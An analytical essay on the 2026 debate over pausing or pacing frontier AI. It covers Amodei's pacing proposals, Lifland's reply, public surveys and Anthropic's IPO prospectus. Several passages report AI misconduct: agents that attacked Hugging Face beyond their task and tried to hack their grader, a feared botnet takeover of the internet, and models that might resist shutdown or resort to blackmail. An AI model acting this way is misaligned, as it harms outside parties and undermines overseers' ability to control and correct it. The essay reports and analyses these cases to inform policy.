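How long a pause would delay new treatments depends partly on how long clinical trials take. If trials and approval stay as slow as they are now, tools that made discovery ten times faster would get a drug to patients almost as soon as instant discovery would. People who doubt that general AI can shorten trials should therefore expect to lose less from a pause than Amodei does. General AI might still find treatments that people using those tools would miss.

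#### How hard the line is to draw

Aguirre acknowledges that computation is an imperfect measure of capability. He cites research on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier models, five years from now 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today, since 2.5⁵ is about 98. Governments would have to cut the cap about a hundredfold over that period to keep capability at the same level.

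A limit on autonomy is also hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that users can't easily make autonomous. Google's AI co-scientist already consists of several agents that run on a general-purpose model, so regulators would have to decide whether it is a tool or too close to AGI.

Narrow systems can be dangerous too. Aguirre says a specialised AI with expert knowledge of viruses should face stricter rules even if it is passive. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that he might exempt AI trained solely for biology and biotechnology from a ban, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban at all.

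The Sanders-Casar bill shows how much the definition of superintelligence matters. An early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Many current models arguably do that already. The definition in the introduced version is narrower because it covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains, but it doesn't specify which domains count or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

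A treaty would need limits that inspectors can check in another country. MIRI's Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign from dangerous AI when verifying compliance. A low cap on computation is easier to check than a rule that requires judging an AI's autonomy, but it also bans more research that is harmless.

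A pause treaty could offer access to the permitted tools as an incentive to join. In *Pause World*, Elmore notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy, and asks how the world should share AI's benefits with countries that had no AI programmes. A country that expected useful medical AI in return would have more reason to sign.

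### Benefits that depend on survival

Pause advocates argue that nobody can benefit from a cure if AI has killed everyone. Aguirre makes the milder point that the most promising health innovations would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or social collapse. Some advocates conclude that nobody should count AI's benefits at all until human survival is likely.

That conclusion goes too far. If AI either kills everyone or delivers the promised benefits, then:

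expected benefit = chance of survival × benefit if people survive

PauseAI cites surveys in which AI researchers gave an average probability of 14 percent to a very bad outcome, such as human extinction. If that were the chance of extinction, the benefits of AI would keep 86 percent of their expected value. They would lose almost all of it only if extinction were nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is with present methods.

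The formula also leaves out what people would lose to extinction. A 14 percent chance of extinction reduces the expected value of the cures by 14 percent, but it also puts at risk all the years that 8.2 billion people would have lived without the cures. The argument for pausing rests mainly on this loss, and advocates can accept every forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace" and still argue for a pause.

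The argument from survival is a good objection to visions of AI's benefits that don't include a probability, such as Amodei's. Mowshowitz says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that they open with stories about AI's great potential.

### Consent

PauseAI compares frontier AI to a new aeroplane whose engineers see a 14 percent chance of a crash, and says that everyone is now boarding it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also sees a serious risk. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A farmer who has never heard of Anthropic would face the same risk as a customer who buys access to Claude, though only the customer has made some choice about AI.

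Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient helps to explain the objection. A patient may reasonably choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent even if the operation would probably help. AI companies are in the surgeon's position and are making the decision for everyone, so large benefits do not answer the objection.

But no society requires every person to agree to every risk. Drivers and power stations endanger people who never consented, and elected governments decide how much danger to allow. A pause also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as a dying patient who would gladly accept the risk from AI. Whether deaths from a pause count as much as deaths from AI depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people think it is, but a strict utilitarian would compare only the results.

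The consent argument is therefore more convincing as a demand for public authority than as a right for each person to veto AI. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders says that the American people and people throughout the world must determine humanity's future. Aguirre calls it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity has no part in the discussion. This is hard to fix because Congress can represent Americans but not Kenyans, and no existing body can decide for everyone. PauseAI's treaty would come closest, but it needs every UN member to sign.

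Amodei accepts part of this demand, since he wants the US government to be able to block dangerous models. His plan would let companies go ahead unless the government stopped them, while PauseAI and the Sanders-Casar bill would make them wait for approval.

### What people say in surveys

Recent American surveys can show whether the public wants the labs to continue as they are. The answers depend heavily on the question.

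| Survey (all September 2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Data for Progress | Whether voters would support a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News | Views on the speed of AI development, its benefits and its dangers | Americans want to slow it, but not stop it |

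AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that slightly fewer than half consider competing with China highly important. About three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans.

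Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found majority support in both parties, including 63 percent of Republicans, for a proposal that combined the pause and the ban. Respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both, so the survey can't show how popular a pause is by itself.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* gives more support to Amodei's position. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they are also optimistic about scientific advances. Support for slowing development without stopping it fits pacing at least as well as a pause, although some respondents may have taken "stop" to mean stopping permanently.

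In 2025, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, cited the institute's own poll to claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Opposing a race is much easier than supporting a ban, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a pause.

The surveys make it hard for the labs to claim that the public approves of their current speed, but they don't show that people would accept a pause if it delayed AI's benefits. A pollster could test this by asking, for example, whether respondents would wait ten more years for a cancer cure if the delay cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent. American surveys also don't measure what the other 96 percent of humanity wants.

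### Companies that judge their own risks

Even someone who thinks the benefits could justify the risk may not want Anthropic to make that judgement, because much of the company's value depends on more capable models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects many problems with this, but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

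A financial interest doesn't prove that a company is wrong, and governments have interests too. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", so a US regulator under his control might be less cautious than Anthropic. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent judges, but those judges might not choose a pause.

People who speak against their own financial interest provide stronger evidence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill while still working there. Their views may not be typical of their colleagues', but they know the technology well and had reasons to keep quiet.

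### Amodei's three reasons against a pause

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons:

- Authoritarian states must not build AI first.
- AI has great benefits.
- He believes that it is possible to build AI safely.

The danger from authoritarian states is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker one to a treaty that also binds China, which most of these groups ultimately want. Amodei would have to show that China wouldn't sign or that nobody could detect cheating, and he has argued elsewhere that no such deal would be enforceable.

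AI's benefits are a reason to build it eventually. They count against a pause only to the extent that people lose something by waiting, which depends on how long the pause lasts and what specialised AI can deliver in the meantime.

The belief that safe AI is possible doesn't settle when to build it. MIRI's proposed agreement is meant to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which implies that development may one day be safe. A pause could give researchers time to learn how to make it safe. The belief supports continuing now only if developers can learn this quickly enough while they build.

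None of the reasons directly shows that a pause is infeasible. The best evidence that it is infeasible is the lack of political support. The Sanders-Casar bill has little chance in the current Congress, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. But political will can change, partly in response to what companies as rich as Anthropic choose to support.

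### The AI Futures Project's answer

Lifland replied on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay. He called it a step in the right direction but objected to Amodei's apparent view that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland believes making them that small would take many years. He doesn't expect researchers to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI's help. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

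His plan has three steps:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for example on the terms MIRI has proposed.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

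This is a better answer to Amodei's fear of authoritarian states than a permanent pause by one country, because it includes a way to restart. But the initial pause would use up some of the American lead. If the lead is six to 12 months, negotiators would have to reach a deal or recognise failure within that time, and China could prolong the talks while it caught up. Tighter chip controls would give the negotiators more time.

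Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's own measures would gain. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before a new model helps to build the next one | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

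The model also suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next AI model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He stresses that his estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain, and they are based on the assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. If they are roughly right, that wait would gain less than half a year, while he thinks safety will take many years.

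## How the labs combine the promise of benefits with calls to slow down

In 2026 the labs began to ask for slower progress without withdrawing any of their promises about AI's benefits. The two positions can be compatible, since someone who wants AI to cure cancer has reason both to build it and to avoid ruining the project by rushing. But the size of the benefits doesn't determine how fast to go, and a company can cite them to defend almost any speed.

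### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of the frontier labs published an open letter calling for pacing two months before Amodei made his own call. They first wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", then warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories a day after publication. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

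According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the signatories wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company gives up little by endorsing the ability to slow down, because it may never have to do so. Altman was similarly tentative in an interview the same day, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

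Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find three claims in the letter: that the labs are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to manage the risk. The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, since slowing down could also delay cures and cheap robotic labour. Fist and Khan still want the United States to prepare now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They think good preparation might even let AI advance faster and spread more widely than it does today.

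### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June 2026, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and wanted them to move faster. By September he also wanted AI development to slow down.

Amodei opens his September essay with the benefits: cures for most major diseases, faster economic growth, "a world of abundance and empowerment" and a renaissance of democracy. He then lists the risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He repeats that not building AI could cost humanity these benefits, but adds that "building it too fast is reckless".

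The labs therefore argue that AI is worth building for its benefits but too risky to build at full speed, which leaves a very wide range of possible speeds. Amodei asks for a "balanced rate" at which progress "will still seem fast", but this could mean capabilities growing at 90 percent of their present speed or at half of it.

#### Why now and not in 2023

Two developments changed his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement. METR has since given this concern some support. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimates that AI doing AI research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

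The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attack is good evidence that the faults exist, but the timetable for the botnet is Amodei's guess.

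Amodei dismisses the slowdown proposed in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study, though they have plenty now. He would use the time from a slowdown today for alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), interpretability and more testing, and to help labs make fewer operational mistakes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

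This is a good explanation of why alignment researchers could use the time better today, but it works less well for everything else a slowdown allows. Companies didn't need dangerous models to let evaluators into their offices, and governments didn't need them to draft laws or work out how to verify a treaty. Amodei also wants the extra time for public debate, which would have been just as useful in 2023. He now complains that laws take a long time to pass, but lawmakers might have finished some by now if they had started during a slowdown three years ago.

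#### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some useful agreements are legally difficult and would need government support.
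3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In September, Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, letting evaluators in. This doesn't slow development by itself, and the slowdown depended on others. But evaluators make the other steps more practical, because companies are more likely to keep to a limit if someone trustworthy can tell them whether their rivals are cheating.

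### The November sequel

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei turns the plan into five principles for US legislation and reports what Anthropic has already done. The table combines his outline with details from Freedom Bunker and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require of every frontier lab | What Anthropic says it does already |
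|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before the lab trains an advanced model or uses it internally | Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off an assessment before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release | It is holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the lab, on the model of bank supervision | It has begun working with them |
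| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor, which an agency could extend | A wait of 14 days, with an exemption for safety work |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds that a lab must meet before advancing further | It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei compares the speed limit to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

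Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that it has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 others to follow. These steps don't depend on other companies or on Congress, unlike the longer wait, the power to block releases and the industry-wide thresholds.

Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. thezvi also quotes him as saying that complying with the new law should not protect companies from liability for harm they carelessly cause. This makes the proposal less convenient for Anthropic, since large companies often accept regulation in exchange for protection from state laws and lawsuits.

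Some critics suspect that the speed limit would force rivals to wait while Anthropic catches up. It probably wouldn't help Anthropic catch up with other American labs. If they all had to wait 90 days, the leader would start and finish its wait first, so it would keep its lead. Chinese labs would gain more, because the law wouldn't bind them. Two 90-day waits add up to about six months, the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. American labs would lose less than that, because they could continue other research during each wait.

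### What the labs held back

Anthropic's main pause is in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January.

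Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, though only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Three weeks later, Amodei announced the hold on new frontier releases. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

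Holding back a release also differs from holding back training, because a company can still test an unreleased model, learn from it and use it to speed up its own research. People familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI say both labs have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have released. Holding back releases therefore protects the public from misuse, but does less to keep capabilities from advancing faster than safety research inside the labs.

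Outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a missed deadline. One critic accused Anthropic of falling behind schedule and presenting the slip as restraint. But Anthropic had told investors in October, a month before the essay, that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights. The company therefore didn't invent the delay for the essay, but the model still may not have been ready to train in November. An embedded evaluator with access to the original schedule could check whether it was.

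At the end of September, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI was reacting to one model's results, while Anthropic says its training delay is a precaution. When Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay, he said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. He also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own stock offering while safety risks were mounting, whereas Anthropic listed its shares in November.

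Google DeepMind's leadership also endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Google has shown less sign of slowing. It released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that led Amodei to ask for a slowdown.

### What Anthropic told its investors

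Anthropic's prospectus is another way to check what the company believes, because investors can sue if it misleads them. On the cover, Anthropic reminds investors of its duty to balance profit against its public purpose. That duty would give its directors a legal basis for slowing down. Outside shareholders could hardly stop the directors, since the founders can outvote them on most matters, so the company can't convincingly blame its shareholders for its pace.

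Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It mentions misuse, weapons and systems that replicate or act with little supervision. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28 percent. Risk factors took up at most 15 percent of SpaceX's prospectus. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the page count is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Many of the warnings also end by describing the harm to Anthropic's business, as investors would expect.

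Anthropic says its use of AI in research could speed up development "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In its IPO filing, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also says flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic later amended the filing to add that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It has not found that any current model exceeds the threshold, but it admits that it has sometimes been slow to notice such acceleration and might not recognise it in time in future.

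Anthropic's draft prospectus presents speed as a commercial necessity. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. It also wrote that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) discusses the call for a slowdown alongside the company's roughly $900 billion in commitments, which it can pay for only if sales grow.

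#### Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic writes of systems that "were misused" or "allowed to operate" with great autonomy, without naming who would misuse or allow them. Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic plays down its role in a possible extinction, but elsewhere in the filing the company tells investors directly that its own models might resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail.

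He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. This is a little too strong, because the same prospectus discloses the pretraining delay, which did not depend on other companies doing the same, and Anthropic has since added the 14-day wait. He is right about the larger measures, which Anthropic still makes conditional on the rest of the industry.

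Mowshowitz's boldest claim is that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. The published passages of the filing confirm that Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research and sees this as both an opportunity and a danger. But Anthropic says it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Mowshowitz's claim therefore fits the filing only if self-improvement means AI doing more and more of the research under human supervision, rather than replacing the researchers.

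That distinction also keeps Anthropic's business plan compatible with Amodei's essays, which reject only full automation. But it makes the boundary very important, and Anthropic has warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration in time. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

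### Slowing down to go faster

Some supporters of pacing deny that it requires giving up much progress. Venkatesh Rao sums up his position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He is adapting a military saying, which means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time than they saved.

Applied to AI, the idea is plausible. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". If a disaster led governments to shut down frontier development, the cures would arrive much later than they would after a modest slowdown. For someone who cares only about getting AI's benefits soon, a delay is worthwhile if

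delay < reduction in the chance of a shutdown × length of the shutdown

Suppose a disaster would stop development for two years, or 104 weeks. A six-week delay would reduce the expected time lost if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than about 6 percentage points. A one-year delay would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points, and a two-year delay could never reduce the expected time lost.

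The argument therefore supports short delays much better than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, unless a shutdown would last a very long time. A longer slowdown needs a different justification, such as preventing deaths or a permanent loss of control. Anyone making that case should admit that slowing down may postpone the cures, and argue that the added safety justifies the delay.

### Which statements fit together

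Many of the apparent contradictions in the labs' positions disappear if slowing down works only when every lab does it. Anthropic can then consistently call for an industry-wide slowdown while releasing models as fast as its rivals, much as a company can campaign for a carbon tax and still run its factories. David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. That would follow only if Amodei thought the company increased the danger, and he believes it reduces it.

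The length of the slowdown Amodei wants is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position. He wants to gain a year or two without giving up America's lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than a year. To gain more than that, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, for example with stricter export controls, or persuade China to slow down too. Yet he rejects a pause partly because he doesn't trust authoritarian states to stop. He could reply that China might accept slower growth more readily than a complete halt, but his plan still needs some of the cooperation he considers too unreliable for a pause.

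His appeal to collective action also fits poorly with his demand in September that every frontier company act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That duty applies to each company whatever its rivals do. Anthropic has met part of it by moving staff to safety work and delaying pretraining. A company whose agents had just attacked another firm might be expected to do more before its next major release, but Anthropic put out Opus 5.5 ten days later.

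Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had ignored it. The statement would become a commitment if Anthropic named in advance a result that would make it stop, and let the embedded evaluators decide whether that result had occurred.

The best evidence that Anthropic puts the warning first would be a delay that it continued while a rival moved ahead, giving up the sales and influence that its whole strategy depends on. The January decision could provide that evidence if Anthropic found the new model's security inadequate and kept waiting while OpenAI or Google released something better. Starting on time would prove little either way, because the security work might be finished. The hold on releases is a similar test, and becomes more convincing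 the longer it lasts, since Anthropic has told investors that it needs frequent releases to compete.

Anthropic could also adopt the 60-day wait now, without an act of Congress. Lifland's estimates suggest this would set it back a few months at most, though even that could be most of its lead over an American rival.

Finally, Anthropic could show that it is using the time it gains for safety research. The Indian Express reported that safety work received 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. If the share is still 6 percent next July, most of the extra computing time will have gone to other work.

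## Whether benefit visions make acceleration more acceptable

Amodei promises cures for most diseases and asks for slower progress in the same essay, and readers may respond more to one message than the other. A benefit vision legitimises acceleration if people who could resist faster building resist less because of it:

legitimising effect = resistance without the vision − resistance with the vision

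Suppose half the public opposes faster AI development. A year later, 60 percent of people who never heard about the cures AI might bring oppose it, compared with 55 percent of otherwise similar people who did. Opposition has grown in both groups, so the overall trend would not show that hearing about the cures kept it 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

Making acceleration more acceptable to people is different from justifying it. If the promised cures are realistic, someone who drops their objections after reading about them may be responding sensibly. People can also welcome powerful AI and still object to how fast companies build it.

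| Audience | How it could resist | Evidence of a legitimising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and recruits | Turn down jobs, resign or refuse certain work | The promised benefits persuade people to take or keep jobs they would otherwise refuse |
| Investors | Withhold money or attach conditions | They invest more, or demand fewer safeguards, because of the benefits |
| Rival labs | Hold back from a race | They speed up because a benefit vision makes that easier to defend |
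| The public | Protest, or vote for limits | Support for limits falls among people who hear about the benefits |

### Staff and recruits

A lab's employees have unusual power over its speed because there are so few of them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee.

Some of the best-known recruits say they joined because of safety rather than cures. Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character, was asked in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* why she wants to do this work. She answered, "The possibility that it makes AI go well." Carlsmith came to Anthropic after years of studying hypotheses that someone had summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Amodei did move into AI for medicine, but ten years before he wrote his essay. These three may not be typical,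 since an engineer who joins for the salary has less reason to explain that in public.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later came to see AI as the most exciting opportunity on the planet. At OpenAI he worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if they needed to. Neither this assumption nor his excitement about AI depended on a promise of cures. He continued working on pretraining even after a friend argued that it could be dangerous for the world.

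Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the researcher, Coxon, thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. If he is right, Anthropic's staff accept the pace mainly because of their rivals. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he warned that excessive fear of OpenAI and China could become an excuse for going faster.

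Coxon gave up money by resigning two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He kept his OpenAI shares, but called them "blood money" at a Stanford event in November, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A slowdown could lower the value of those shares, which would make his warning more believable. But some AI boosters think his resignation was part of a campaign for rules that favour the biggest companies, which include OpenAI.

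At Stanford, Coxon also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He accused the labs of giving "lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. He was guessing at their motives, but it is plausible that promises of caution do more than promises of cures to reassure employees who fear that AI will kill everyone. The frontier-lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had high hopes for AI but still asked for the means to slow it down.

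None of this shows how many people a benefit vision has persuaded to take a job. Anthropic could find out by asking everyone who accepts or declines an offer why they did so, and by checking whether its acceptance rate changed after October 2024.

### Investors

Anthropic gave investors a shorter version of Amodei's vision. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quotes the company's claim in its prospectus that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". Anthropic also argued that AI could change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for its aim of benefiting humanity. The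 company said it could not assure investors that it would achieve this purpose.

It is hard to tell whether the vision made a difference, because investors had strong financial reasons to buy the shares even if they ignored the forecasts about cancer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that coding was the best-proven use of the company's AI. He thought the company had not yet worked out how to make its life sciences research lucrative.

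Isomorphic Labs is better evidence that a vision of AI's benefits can attract capital. Its investors put in billions before it had tested a drug in people, so they were paying largely for what it might achieve. But they were funding drug design, which speeds up frontier AI only indirectly, if at all.

### Rival labs

Altman published his vision of AI's benefits, "The Intelligence Age", in September 2024, about three weeks before Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, and he expected people eventually to fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics. He used these benefits to argue for more chips and energy, warning that AI would otherwise become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich.

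He published two more such essays in 2025. In "Three Observations" (February), he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year, and that he saw no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop soon. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June), he wrote that the takeoff had started and predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He also wanted developers to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

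Altman's essays support acceleration more directly than Amodei's because he goes straight from AI's benefits to the need for investment. Amodei spends much of his 2024 essay on what limits intelligence and admits which of his forecasts are only hopes, which makes him more likely to persuade a sceptical reader. He was also better known for his warnings, and people tend to trust a speaker who seems to have little reason to exaggerate. In 2025 he told Kantrowitz that he and Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than some self-described optimists and accelerationists, according to Singju Post's transcript.

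Amodei's credibility may have made similar claims from Altman sound more reasonable, but it can't explain how Altman's essay was received in its first few weeks, because Amodei's came out later. If investors or officials had cited Amodei's forecasts when they approved OpenAI's expansion, that would be good evidence of his influence. But OpenAI had its own reasons to expand, and Altman didn't need Amodei's help to imagine a bright future.

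Amodei's reputation may have done more to help the case for slowing down, since the leaders of rival labs quickly endorsed his September 2026 essay. Hassabis already agreed with much of it, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). He had warned in July that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding and had proposed an industry body to test frontier models before release.

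### The public

Altman doubts that the industry has convinced the public of AI's benefits. About a week before Coxon resigned, he told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of communicating them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44 percent expected a positive effect, but so did 84 percent of the experts.

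Experts were over three times as likely as the public to expect a good outcome, yet a little over half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. Experts differ from the public in many other ways, including how much they know about the risks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of optimism. But it does show that people can believe in AI's benefits and still want limits on it.

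Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But the study tested whether one worry crowds out another, so it doesn't establish whether reading about AI's benefits makes people more willing to accept faster development.

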